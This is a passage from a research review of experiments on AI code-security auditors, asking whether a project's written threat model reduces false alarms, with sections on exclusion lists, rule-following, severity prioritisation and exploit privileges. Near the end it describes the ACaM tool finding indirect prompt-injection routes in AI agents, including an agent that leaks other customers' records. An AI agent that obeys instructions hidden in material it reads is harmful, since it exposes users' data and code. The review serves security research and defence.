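Only four false alarms occurred because a tool didn't follow its prompt or the definition of the weakness. Taken at face value, these results mean that a scope statement could prevent almost none of the false alarms.

### Why the counts disagree

Li and colleagues' list of causes has no entry for an attacker with unrealistic powers or an input that the project trusts. Because the converter's settings-file crash is real and the fault is in the code, they might well have counted it as a true vulnerability and never sorted it by cause. They describe giving Codex the warning and the project's code to judge by, and mention no statement of what each project trusts. Some of the 546 warnings they counted as true could therefore be scope errors.

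The crash could also have gone into the largest group. Many of the tools look for paths from a "source", where untrusted data enters, to a "sink", where it can do damage. Whether a settings file is a source depends on who writes it. A tool that wrongly treats it as one has misclassified a point in the program, and Li and colleagues could reasonably put the error in that group. Their published examples are ordinary misreadings of code, so there is no particular reason to think that many of the 3,734 are scope errors. But some could be, even though the list has no category for scope errors.

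The researchers gave each false alarm the first cause that applied, checking in order whether the tool had picked out the wrong points in the program, followed the program incorrectly, misunderstood what the code does, or ignored its prompt. If the tool had both misunderstood the code and ignored its prompt, the false alarm would count only as a misunderstanding, so the figure of four for ignored prompts is a minimum.

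The tools also differ a good deal from SPECA. Of the 5,896 false alarms, 1,888 came from the conventional analysers, which don't read prompts. Another 1,870 came from one AI tool, IRIS, running on the old GPT-4 model. Without IRIS on GPT-4, the share of false alarms that were misclassified program points falls from 63% to 52%. Codex and Claude Code, the two general-purpose agents and the closest match to current AI auditors, produced only 112 false alarms between them, of which 46 (41%) were misclassified points.

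The most important difference between the two studies is probably the stage at which they sorted the findings. Li and colleagues sorted raw warnings. Kamba and Sannai sorted reports that a person had already checked and chosen to submit, to a contest that required a working proof of concept for anything above informational. Both steps remove code errors much better than scope errors. Suppose an auditor produces 80 code errors and 20 scope errors, and a reviewer catches 90% of the code errors but none of the scope errors. Scope errors then make up 20% of the false alarms before the review and 71% after it. The same auditor could therefore produce results like those of either study, depending on whether its false alarms are counted before or after review.

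This affects which teams benefit most from a scope statement. A team that sends raw output to its engineers may first have to deal with false alarms caused by misread code. If a team already tests every finding, a larger share of its remaining false alarms will be about trust, which a scope statement can help prevent.

The targets also matter. In a contest, judges enforce written rules about whom to trust, so a report can be right about the code but wrong about the threat model. There are fewer ways to make that mistake with a memory leak inside Linux, which is usually a flaw whoever the attacker is.

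Written information can also help with code errors, provided it is about the code. CodeQL, a conventional analyser, gave 6,345 warnings about the multimedia program GPAC. Of these, 4,827 arose because the program didn't check whether certain functions had returned an empty result, which those functions never do under the project's conventions. An AI auditor could learn this from one sentence in the documentation. In a separate test on 50 known memory leaks, Li and colleagues gave four tools a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. With the list, Codex found 45 of the leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. This test compared results with and without the written information, which was not done for the trust levels, but it measured missed flaws rather than false alarms, and the list contained nothing about attackers.

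### What coding after the fact can establish

Sorting rejected findings by cause is a good way to discover a problem. The Fusaka results are strong evidence that a wrong belief about trust can get past both an AI auditor and its human reviewer and spoil a large part of an audit, but much weaker evidence of how common this is. If the 37 rejections were independent, the true share of threat-model errors could plausibly be between 41% and 71%. But they were far from independent, because most of the 21 threat-model errors apparently repeat one mistake. A team that had read the rules differently on that point might have reported a share close to zero.

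Sorting false alarms by cause also takes judgment. For example, a report that assumes a hostile execution client could fit under threat-model misalignment, out of scope or incorrect analysis. Kamba and Sannai coded the failures of their own system and then built a remedy for the largest category. That isn't improper, and they had no control over the judges' rejections. But they list the subjectivity of the coding as a limitation and give no figure for how often two coders agreed. Li and colleagues had two people code the initial sample separately before settling their differences, which is better, although nobody outside the team checked the labels.

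A more basic limit is that rejected findings can't show how many scope errors an auditor would drop after reading a correct statement, or how many valid findings it would drop too. Measuring this requires running the auditor again with the correct statement and counting both accepted and rejected findings. Neither SPECA paper reports that comparison. The 54 Fusaka submissions would be a natural place to start, since the judges have already ruled on each one and the sentence to correct is known.

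## Experiments that change the reporting rules

The published experiment closest to a comparison of runs with and without a scope statement used an exclusion list that a vendor had built into its product. Without the list, the auditor found more real vulnerabilities, and its precision hardly changed.

In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment alongside VulnBench 2.0, their benchmark for tools that search source code for security flaws. All five researchers work for Snyk, which sells one of the tools they tested.

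### The benchmark

VulnBench 2.0 consists of 20 open-source web applications with a total of 108 known vulnerabilities. Some were already present in deliberately insecure demonstration applications, and the researchers planted the others with an AI coding assistant. For each one, they recorded the path of the attacker's data from source to sink and verified a working exploit. An outside attacker can therefore reach all 108, unlike the image converter's crash, which only a trusted operator can cause.

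To earn credit, a finding must name the right class of flaw. For 90 of the 108 vulnerabilities, it must also locate both the source and the sink to within two lines, while one correct location is enough for the other 18. This prevents a tool from scoring just by naming the right file, but it can also undercount what the tool found. Codex Security, OpenAI's security scanner, found the right file for 80 vulnerabilities when running the GPT-5.6 Sol model but earned credit for only 34. It often gave the line where a function begins when the dangerous line was a little further down.

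Snyk's own scanner, Snyk Code, which applies fixed rules and takes no prompt, matched 89 vulnerabilities. Claude Code matched 85 when running Anthropic's Opus 5 model at a high effort setting with the built-in command `/security-review`. Snyk Code found 16 that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code found 12 that Snyk Code missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### An exclusion list inside a product

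Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* presents the command as a check for developers to run before committing code. The command's prompt includes about thirty exclusions and precedents intended to reduce false alarms. Tal and colleagues chose three classes of flaw that the prompt excludes or restricts before looking at how each tool had performed on them.

The prompt rules out *regular-expression denial of service* (ReDoS) completely. In a ReDoS attack, the attacker sends text that takes a program so long to compare with a search pattern that the server hangs. The model may report the other two classes, *open redirects* and *prototype pollution*, only if it has extremely high confidence. An open redirect lets an attacker build a link to a trustworthy site that forwards the visitor to a malicious one. Prototype pollution is a JavaScript flaw in which an attacker's input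 alters a template that many objects share.

Twenty of the 108 vulnerabilities belong to these classes. Snyk Code matched 18 of them and Claude Code nine, although Claude Code did slightly better than Snyk Code on most of the rest. The exclusion list could explain its lower count on these classes, but the model could also be bad at finding these flaws. When Claude Code missed one, it usually reported no flaw of that class anywhere in the application, as we would expect under either explanation.

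The researchers therefore ran the same model again at the same effort setting without the command. In its place they put a short request to audit all the source files, trace each vulnerability from source to sink and output every distinct finding. The run failed twice on one application, leaving 19 applications with 105 vulnerabilities. The results were:

| Class of flaw | Built-in rule | Vulnerabilities | Matched with the built-in prompt | Matched without it |
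|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDoS | Do not report | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Open redirect | Only at extremely high confidence | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Prototype pollution | Only at extremely high confidence | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| *These three classes* | | *20* | *9* | *16* |
| Cross-site scripting in React and Angular | Only if the code uses unsafe display functions | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| All others | | 78 | 69 | 71 |
| *Total* | | *105* | *83* | *93* |

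(Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. React and Angular are toolkits for building web pages that normally prevent it.)

The two runs disagreed on seven vulnerabilities in the three classes, and the run without the built-in prompt found all seven. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 64 tries. Tal and colleagues had decided in advance what would count as support for their explanation: at least five more matches in the three classes, disagreements at least three to one in the same direction, and a change of no more than five percentage points elsewhere. When they set these criteria, they had seen some overall scores but no results by class.

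### Obedience or general caution

The loss was concentrated in the three classes where the rules applied. With the built-in prompt, the share of vulnerabilities matched fell from 80% to 45% in those classes, but only from 91% to 88% among the 78 others. This suggests that the auditor had not merely become stricter, which should have reduced reports of every kind of flaw. Both runs also shared a system prompt (standing instructions) to identify all reachable vulnerabilities, which conflicted with the exclusions. The model apparently gave priority to the narrower rules.

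Some of the pattern may instead come from the built-in prompt's other instructions, which tell the model to report only flaws that it is more than 80% confident someone could exploit, and to concentrate on those of high and medium severity. Developers often regard open redirects as minor, so a general severity threshold would remove many of them even if the list never mentioned them, while removing very few flaws in more serious classes such as SQL injection. The experiment removed the list and these instructions together, so it can't separate their effects.

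ReDoS is the clearest case of the tool following an exclusion. Tal and colleagues tested three versions of Claude Code with the command, and none reported the ReDoS flaws in the three applications that had one. Without the command, Opus 5 reported ReDoS in all three applications and located two of the flaws well enough to earn credit. So it could find them, and the exclusion or something else in the prompt kept them out of the report. This evidence comes from only three vulnerabilities.

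The evidence for prototype pollution is weak. Even with the built-in prompt, Opus 5 reported the class in every application where it occurred, and it lost credit for two of the six only because of the locations it gave. The shared system prompt may have contributed, since it lists prototype pollution, but not open redirect or ReDoS, among its example labels for findings. If so, an example elsewhere in the instructions can weaken an exclusion, and anyone writing a scope statement would need to check the rest of the prompt for such examples.

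### What happened to precision

Precision was 74.8% with the built-in prompt and 73.2% without it. Together with the number of matches, those percentages imply the following counts:

| | With the built-in prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 111 | 127 |
| Matched a known vulnerability | 83 | 93 |
| Matched none | 28 | 34 |
| Precision | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Recall | 79% | 89% |

With the built-in prompt, a developer would have 16 fewer findings to read but would also learn of ten fewer real vulnerabilities. The auditor lost about 11% of its valid findings and 18% of its other findings, so precision rose by 1.5 percentage points. Anyone who looked only at precision would conclude that the list was harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

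Even the small improvement may not be real, because a finding that matches nothing in the answer key isn't necessarily false. Tal and colleagues examined 15 such findings from the main benchmark that several AI tools had reported and Snyk Code had not. They judged 13 to be real, one borderline and one intended behaviour. Findings that several tools agree on are probably more reliable than most, so the 28 and 34 unmatched findings may well include a higher proportion of mistakes than that sample. The researchers didn't sort these unmatched findings by cause, so the number of scope errors is unknown. They also didn't count the harmless candidates that the auditor passed over, which are needed to calculate discrimination (d′).

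The unmatched findings are also the result most likely to change if the experiment is repeated. An earlier benchmark, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), ran identical scans five times on ten small JavaScript projects. It found that findings matching the reference list were stable across repetitions, but 80 of the 161 distinct findings outside the list appeared in only one of the five scans. A difference of six unmatched findings between two single runs therefore means very little. The difference of seven matched vulnerabilities in the restricted classes is more trustworthy, although it also comes from one run on each side.

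The run without the built-in prompt also cost 37% less and took about half as long. The command has the model recheck each candidate in a separate step before reporting it, which probably accounts for much of the extra cost.

### How far the result carries

The biggest weakness is that Tal and colleagues replaced the entire request, not just the exclusions. The built-in prompt contains a method for reviewing code, a list of flaws to look for, confidence thresholds and a second filtering step. It was designed for reviewing a change that a developer is about to commit, but the benchmark used it on whole applications. Results on the 78 other vulnerabilities were nearly equal, so these differences probably didn't affect the search much overall, but they could have affected open redirects in particular. The two runs were also about a month apart, and the researchers can't rule out that Anthropic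 changed something in between.

Comparisons of whole products show how much these other parts can matter. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into a project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. An auditor earned credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities when run in OpenAI's general coding tool, but only 47.5% when run in Codex Security, the company's specialised scanner. Anthropic's specialised harness instead raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the cost.

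Codex Security lost ground mostly by reporting nothing:

| GPT-5.6 Sol in | Explained the vulnerability | Reported something else | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General coding tool | 148 | 76 | 41 |
| Codex Security | 126 | 67 | 72 |

Correct explanations fell by 15%, and reports that missed the intended vulnerability (the middle column) fell by 12%. If the scanner had become better at telling good findings from bad ones, the drop should have been mainly in the second group. Instead, the scanner seems to have mostly become stricter about what it reported. This is only a rough indication, because a report that missed the intended vulnerability may have described another real flaw, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision. They also didn't isolate any particular instruction, so we can't tell from the comparison whether reporting rules were responsible.

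Snyk's commercial interest is a reasonable concern about VulnBench, but the prompt swap didn't favor its product. Without the built-in prompt, Claude Code matched 93 of the 105 vulnerabilities and Snyk Code matched 87. The researchers' choice of which vulnerabilities to include in the answer key matters more. Of the 108 they chose, 11 are open redirects, and Snyk Code matched every one of those. The exclusion list would have hidden far fewer vulnerabilities in a benchmark with two open redirects, and more in one with thirty. The seven lost vulnerabilities show that the list can hide real flaws, but not how many it hides in ordinary software.

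The exclusions were also generic, because Anthropic wrote them for every project that might use the command, while a scope statement describes one project. A team that runs a small internal tool might not consider a colleague who makes the server hang to be an attacker. For that team, leaving out ReDoS findings would be correct and would reduce false alarms, even though it lost points in the benchmark. VulnBench counts every omission as a miss because its threat model, in effect, includes any outside attacker and all 14 of its classes of flaw.

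So the experiment is good evidence that a model will leave out certain kinds of flaws when instructed to, and that a badly fitting list hides real vulnerabilities. It provides very little evidence about whether a well-fitting list removes false alarms. To test that, researchers would need to include in the benchmark real behaviour that a project has good reason to ignore, such as the converter's crash, and change only the sentence that excludes it.

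One of the built-in rules does specify whom to trust, like the sentence about who writes the converter's settings file. It treats environment variables (settings that a program receives from the system it runs on) and command-line options as trusted, so an attack that depends on controlling them is invalid. VulnBench couldn't show whether the rule helps, because all its known vulnerabilities begin with an outside attacker's input. Teams can change the generic list, and Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* explains how to edit the command and add an organisation's own directions for filtering false positives.

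### Adding knowledge about code and weaknesses

Other experiments gave models extra information and did measure false alarms. That information described the code or types of weakness in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about scope statements.

In *ZeroFalse* (2025), Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues used ten models to judge warnings from CodeQL, a conventional analyser. The minimal prompt contained the name of the CodeQL rule, the warning message and a piece of code. The full prompt added the data's path from source to sink, a checklist, and 10 to 20 rules about the type of weakness, covering risky patterns, safe patterns, and operations that people often mistake for protection.

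The models' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A false alarm counts as the thing to be found, so recall is the share of false alarms that the model caught. On 58 warnings from seven real projects, nine of the ten models improved with the full prompt. GPT-5 rose from 0.62 to 0.96, catching 32 of the 35 false alarms and dismissing none of the 23 real vulnerabilities. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 0.62 to 0.37 and caught only eight false alarms. On 1,974 artificial test cases, seven models improved and three got worse.

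A model can have a high F1 score and still dismiss real vulnerabilities, which is the loss that matters most here. The small open model gpt-oss-20b had an F1 score of 0.90 on the real projects and caught 33 of the 35 false alarms, one more than GPT-5. But its reported precision of 0.868 implies that it also dismissed five of the 23 real vulnerabilities, so a project that used it as a filter would miss more than a fifth of them.

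Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VulTriage*, used GPT-4o, a much older model than current auditors use, to decide whether single functions were vulnerable. Each vulnerable function came with its repaired version, and the two were nearly identical. Their system added a description of the code's structure, a summary of what the code does, and general descriptions of likely weaknesses from a public catalogue. They then removed one component at a time and tested the result on 131 pairs:

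| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 110 | 58 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Without the weakness descriptions | 108 | 73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The weakness descriptions helped the system distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones, preventing 15 false alarms and catching two more vulnerabilities. Removing the summary of the code's behaviour did more damage than removing the descriptions, raising the number of repaired functions flagged to 78 and lowering the number of vulnerable ones flagged to 102. The full system still flagged 44% of the repaired functions.

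These false alarms are misreadings of the code. A repaired function no longer contains the flaw, so flagging it is wrong whoever the attacker is. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, also deals with this kind of error. It reports that combining models with conventional analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alarms about three kinds of bug, including division by zero.

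ZeroFalse comes closest to addressing trust in its rules for one class of weakness, *trust boundary violation*, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. Those rules cover whether the code checks who a user is and what the user may do. Only GPT-5 and Grok 4 did consistently well on these warnings. But the rules are the same for every project, and Iranmanesh and colleagues changed them together with the data path and the checklist, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

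### Exceptions and long lists of rules

"Do not report ReDoS" is an easy rule to follow because the model only has to recognise a type of flaw. Real threat models contain many conditions. For example, the converter's settings file is trusted unless the settings are embedded in an image from an untrusted source.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on rules of this kind. A simple example is a shop that gives refunds within seven days, but not for opened items unless they are defective. In each of 96 invented situations, the model sees 200 rules and must find the five that matter and combine them to answer a question. The best average score was 54 out of 100. The models correctly applied only 34.6% of the exceptions, the lowest figure among the six kinds of rule feature tested, and even the highest was only 42.7%.

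Even among answers that cited all five relevant rules, about two-thirds misapplied at least one rule they cited. An auditor could likewise quote the sentence about settings files correctly and then wrongly use it to dismiss the flaw in the picture.

The three models tested with lists of different lengths all did worse with longer lists. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 85% of the rules it needed when it was given only those rules, but 59% when they were among 200. A short scope statement that covers the project's actual disputes may therefore work better than a long one meant to cover every possibility. Some makers of audit tools also worry that extra instructions can do harm.

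These scores probably understate what a current auditor can do. Yu and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and newer models have replaced most of those they tested. An auditor can also reread the threat model while examining a particular finding, instead of answering everything at once.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well five models follow many rules at once by having them write short essays under 10 to 160 simple requirements, such as words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that satisfied them all. This result makes the models look worse at following rules than they are, because an essay fails if it breaks even one. A model that follows each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy a list of 30 rules in about 40% of its essays and a list of 80 in only about 9%.

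For an audit, how often the auditor follows each rule matters more than whether it follows every rule. If it fails to apply one exclusion out of thirty, the maintainers get a few extra false alarms, but the other 29 exclusions still work. Missing an exception to an exclusion, such as the one for settings inside pictures, is more serious because the auditor then discards a real vulnerability.

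## Experiments on severity and attacker privileges

A scope statement should affect how severely an auditor rates a flaw, as well as whether it reports the flaw. In the most direct experiment on this, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, telling the models that they worked for a small-town leisure centre instead of a country's only power company hardly changed the urgency they assigned to fixing flaws. Less direct evidence on newer models suggests that they can work within an attacker's limits when a test enforces those limits, but it leaves open whether a written statement would be enough.

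### How the setting enters a severity rating

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores flaws from 0 to 10. Its *base* metrics describe the flaw itself, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Its *environmental* metrics describe how one organisation uses the software. The organisation states how much it depends on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and can override base values that don't hold in its case, such as the privileges an attacker needs.

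Suppose a malformed picture crashes the image converter on a server that accepts pictures from anyone on the internet. The CVSS 3.1 base score is 7.5, or "high". A leisure centre that uses the converter for its photos would hardly notice an outage, so it sets its availability requirement to low, and the score falls to 5.7, or "medium". A power company might use the same converter to show storm damage to the engineers who reroute electricity. With a high availability requirement, the score is 9.3, or "critical".

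The score also depends on who can supply the pictures. If only administrators could, and availability were of ordinary importance, the score would be 4.9. That is still "medium" because CVSS accounts for the attacker needing administrator privileges, but not for the project trusting its administrators. A scope statement, however, can rule out the crash as a vulnerability.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, produces a decision instead of a score. An analyst answers four questions and follows a decision tree to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in a routine update, and "Track\*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. For the converter's crash, the answers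 might be:

| Question | Leisure centre | Power company |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No, but a proof of concept is public | No, but a proof of concept is public |
| Can they automate the attack? | Yes | Yes |
| How much control does it give them? | Partial | Partial |
| How much would it harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing? | Little | A great deal |
| *Outcome* | *Track* | *Attend* |

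If attackers began exploiting the flaw, the leisure centre's outcome would rise to Attend and the power company's to Act.

Only the answer about mission and wellbeing depends on who runs the converter. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) takes the other three answers from public records, such as lists of exploited flaws and existing CVSS entries. The mission answer requires the affected machine's position in an attack graph, which maps how an intruder could move through the network. A model with all the public information about a flaw could therefore still give it the wrong priority.

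### A leisure centre, a supermarket and a power company

In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 to prioritise 384 publicly known vulnerabilities. Each prompt told the model to assume it worked for one of three organisations: a small-town leisure centre, a supermarket chain or the only company generating a country's electricity. The researchers tried 12 styles of prompt, some with worked examples and others that asked the model to criticise and revise its own answer. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

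The models answered the four SSVC questions, and a program applied the decision tree. The researchers took the reference answers on exploitation, automation and technical impact from CISA's published judgements. They supplied the mission answers themselves: low for the leisure centre, medium for the supermarket and high for the power company.

| Model | Right priority | Too high | Too low | No comparable answer |
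|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | 64% | 2% | 15% |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 29% | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 19% | 12% | 16% |

Every model set the priority too high more often than too low. This is weaker evidence that the models exaggerate than it seems, because 79% of the reference outcomes were Track, the lowest of the four, which a model can overrate but not underrate. Picking outcomes at random would give a priority that was too high about nine times as often as one that was too low. ChatGPT's ratio was close to that, at just under ten to one, and DeepSeek's was 12 to one. Only Claude's ratio, at 33 to one, was far higher than chance, while Gemini's errors were much more balanced. A program that always answered Track would have been right more often than any of the models.

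The better test is to keep the flaws the same and change the organisation:

| | Track, leisure centre | Track, power company | Attend or Act, leisure centre | Attend or Act, power company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reference* | *96%* | *48%* | *3%* | *16%* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18% | 19% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 32% | 29% | 44% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 60% | 12% | 19% |

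In the reference answers, the share of flaws that can wait for a routine update halves when the organisation changes from the leisure centre to the power company. No model's share fell by more than about five percentage points, and Claude's rose slightly. DeepSeek and Gemini shifted a little in the right direction.

In the models' defence, the reference may be too crude. It assumes that any flaw at the power company would greatly harm its mission, even one in a photo gallery on its website. A thoughtful analyst might disagree, which would explain why the models didn't recommend more urgent action for the company.

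That wouldn't explain the models' recommendations for the leisure centre. In the SSVC tree, a flaw that would do little harm to the organisation's mission never leads to Act, yet Claude's answers led to Act 62% of the time and ChatGPT's 42%. In those cases, the model must have judged that a flaw at a small-town sports facility could do at least moderate harm to the organisation or to people's health and safety.

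A model that reached Act must also have answered that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, because no other answer leads to Act. According to the reference, that was true of at most 60 of the 384 flaws. So these models usually made two mistakes together: one about the facts of the flaw, much like a code error, and one about the setting, much like a scope error. A clearer description of the leisure centre could have corrected only the mistake about the setting, but that would have been enough to prevent an Act.

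The style of prompt also mattered. Worked examples gave Gemini its best results on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, with an F1 score of 0.79. But on mission and wellbeing, it scored 0.32 to 0.33 with the four styles that included examples and 0.39 to 0.43 with the eight that didn't. Its best mission score came from a prompt that asked it to imagine itself in a given situation. The model may have copied the mission answers in the examples instead of working them out for the organisation it was given. If so, adding sample findings to an auditor's instructions could make it less likely to apply the team's threat model, particularly if the samples come from a project with different users.

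Al Haddad and colleagues didn't include a run with no organisation, so the experiment can't show whether a stated setting is better than none. They also listed the possible answers in the same order every time, and models sometimes favour options near the beginning or end of a list. The most important limitation is that the models are old, and the researchers chose cheap ones even at the time. An auditor built on a current model would probably do better.

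It is hard to say how much taking account of the setting helps. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, a November 2026 review, reports many studies on severity scoring but fewer on prioritisation, which would change the order in which people fix flaws. Developers of systems that take account of the setting don't always test that part. For example, *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026), which describes a system for ranking flaws across a network, measured the benefit of knowing which flaws attackers exploit. It could only illustrate the benefit of knowing the deployment, because its data came from published vulnerability records and not from machines in use.

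### Exploits that needed root

Some evidence on newer models comes from tests that ask them to attack software rather than grade flaws. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and write a working proof of concept for each. The agents had 90 minutes per flaw and were told which source files to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, but not its exact location.

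The attacker's privileges matter most for the 137 Linux flaws. An ordinary user can trigger 98 of them, perhaps to take over a computer shared with other people. Triggering the other 39 requires powers, such as loading new code into the kernel, that normally belong only to root, the account with full control of the machine.

In an earlier evaluation, the researchers had run every proof of concept as root. They later took the successful ones for flaws that an ordinary user can trigger and ran them again as an ordinary user. Most of them failed. The researchers also carried out new runs in which a proof of concept counted only if it worked with the right privileges:

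| Flaws that an ordinary user can trigger | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of concept that worked as root | 73 | 46 |
| Of these, failed as an ordinary user | 49 (67%) | 43 (93%) |
| Of these, still worked | 24 | 3 |
| Flaws solved in new runs that enforced the privilege, out of 98 | 78 | 48 |

The failures show disobedience only if the agents had been told to attack as an ordinary user. Lee and colleagues don't say whether the agents in the earlier evaluation were told this. The prompt template they publish for the benchmark lists the source files, the type of flaw, the expected error and the tool for checking the result, but doesn't mention privileges. The published version is shortened, though, so the full prompt could have mentioned them.

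A missing statement seems the more likely explanation. The earlier evaluation accepted exploits that needed root, so the agents would have gained nothing by working under a stricter limit. When the researchers enforced the limit, both models solved many more flaws as an ordinary user than the replay had suggested, so they were evidently able to stay within it. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers also removed internet access and revised the grading for the new runs.

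The new runs also enforced the privilege limits instead of only describing them. The agents could test an exploit, see it fail and try again, which may have taught them more about the allowed privileges than any sentence in the prompt. An auditor that misapplies a threat-model statement such as "administrators are trusted" gets no such correction unless somebody builds a test for it.

The successful exploits show that an attacker's privileges can be hard to describe in a sentence. Of GPT-5.5's 78 solutions, 68 created a *user namespace*, as did 43 of GPT-5.4's 48. This Linux feature gives ordinary users some of an administrator's powers inside an isolated environment, where they can reach parts of the kernel that are otherwise off limits. Some Linux systems prevent ordinary users from creating these namespaces, and most of the exploits would fail there as written. Whether an ordinary user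 can trigger a particular flaw therefore depends partly on the deployment.

The flaws behind the 49 and 43 failures are real, and an ordinary user can trigger them, so none of the failures was a false alarm about the code. But the agents had demonstrated the flaws only from a privileged position, which proves little. A maintainer who received one of these exploits might reasonably reply that root can already do anything, and close a report about a real vulnerability. An auditor that doesn't account for which privileges matter can therefore cause false alarms, and can also cause a vulnerability to be missed even after finding it.

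### One file, two attackers

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, judged the same set of findings against two kinds of attacker. Their tool, ACaM, searches the source code of AI agents for routes an attacker could use to steal a password, run code or do other damage. It uses fixed rules where it can and a language model for the rest. They ran it on 43 agents from public code repositories.

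The *external attacker* can use only public channels, such as a prompt, an uploaded file or a web page that the agent fetches. The *write-access attacker* can also change some files on the agent's machine or in storage it shares with others, but can't directly change the agent's code.

The tool's largest source of false alarms was agents reading their own internal files. It treated each file as a place where an attacker could hide instructions for the agent's language model. This is almost always wrong for an external attacker, because only the developers can write to those files. The finding is correct when the attacker can write to the file, as with the converter's settings file.

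Santra and colleagues give only combined counts for most of their findings, not how many are valid against each attacker. Of the 1,920 distinct routes they report, 1,692 are *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They name the attacker for only ten findings, which they confirmed with working exploits. Seven of these need only an external attacker and three need write access. The ten were picked from the more serious findings, so the proportions may be quite different among the rest.

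The combined counts also make the false-alarm rate hard to interpret. A separate agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each candidate route and accepted 99.4% of the high-severity routes and 98.4% of the medium-severity ones. The published excerpts from its instructions describe how data moves through the program but don't specify an attacker. A company that worries only about outside attackers can't tell how many of the accepted routes it could ignore.

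The severity ratings seem to depend more on the type of flaw than on how much access the attacker needs. Six of the ten exploits let an attacker run code, and all six are rated critical. Three need only an external attacker, such as someone who plants text in a search result. The other three need an attacker who can already tamper with files the agent uses.

For example, one of the 43 agents answers customers' questions, and an outsider could get it to reveal other customers' records in two of four attempts. It also loads an index file at startup, and anyone able to tamper with that file could make the agent run their code. The tampering is rated critical and the leak only high. That ranking makes sense if many people can write to the machine. If only trusted operators can, the company should fix the leak first, despite its lower rating, and could treat the index file as an ordinary bug.

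### Declaring a product not affected

Software suppliers already make many judgements of this kind in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements, where they declare whether a known flaw, often in a third-party component, affects their product. They can declare the product affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

A supplier that declares a product not affected by a vulnerability is expected to give a reason, and CISA lists five: the product doesn't contain the component, it contains the component but not the faulty code, it never runs that code, an attacker can't control the code, or existing protections block the attack. An auditor could check the first three by reading the software, but the fourth depends on who is trusted.

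Suppose a photo-printing kiosk contains the image converter and writes the settings file itself. When somebody publishes the flaw in how the converter reads settings, the kiosk's maker can declare the product not affected, because customers can't control those settings. A rival kiosk with the same converter is affected if it lets customers load settings from a memory stick.

This would make a good test of whether a model can judge a flaw in context. The model would receive a known flaw, a product and its threat model, and would have to say whether the product is affected and why. A wrong "affected" would be a false alarm, and a wrong "not affected" would be a missed vulnerability. Asking for the reason would expose a model that reached the right answer by misreading the code. Suppliers' published statements could provide the correct answers. Somebody would need to check a sample of them first,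 because suppliers save themselves work by declaring a product unaffected.

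## Experiments on statements that call code safe or unsafe

Changing only the text around a piece of code can change how often a model calls the code vulnerable by 20 percentage points or more. The two main experiments on this didn't use threat models, but a scope statement is also text outside the code that tells an auditor what to worry about, so an auditor might respond to it similarly.

### Six pairs of introductions

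Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each, one function at a time. A short introduction came before each function. The researchers wrote six pairs of introductions, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the models flagged code after the alarming version, averaged over the eight models:

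| Subject of the introduction | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's security experience | Senior engineer | New junior developer | +11 | +11 |
| Author's record on performance | Good | Poor | +15 | +14 |
| Why the answer matters | Avoiding delays | Preventing a breach | +25 | +26 |
| The task | Confirm that the code follows guidelines | Find violations | +20 | +18 |
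| An earlier automated analysis | Safe | Vulnerable | +15 | +14 |
| Checks before merging | Passed | Not passed | +12 | +13 |

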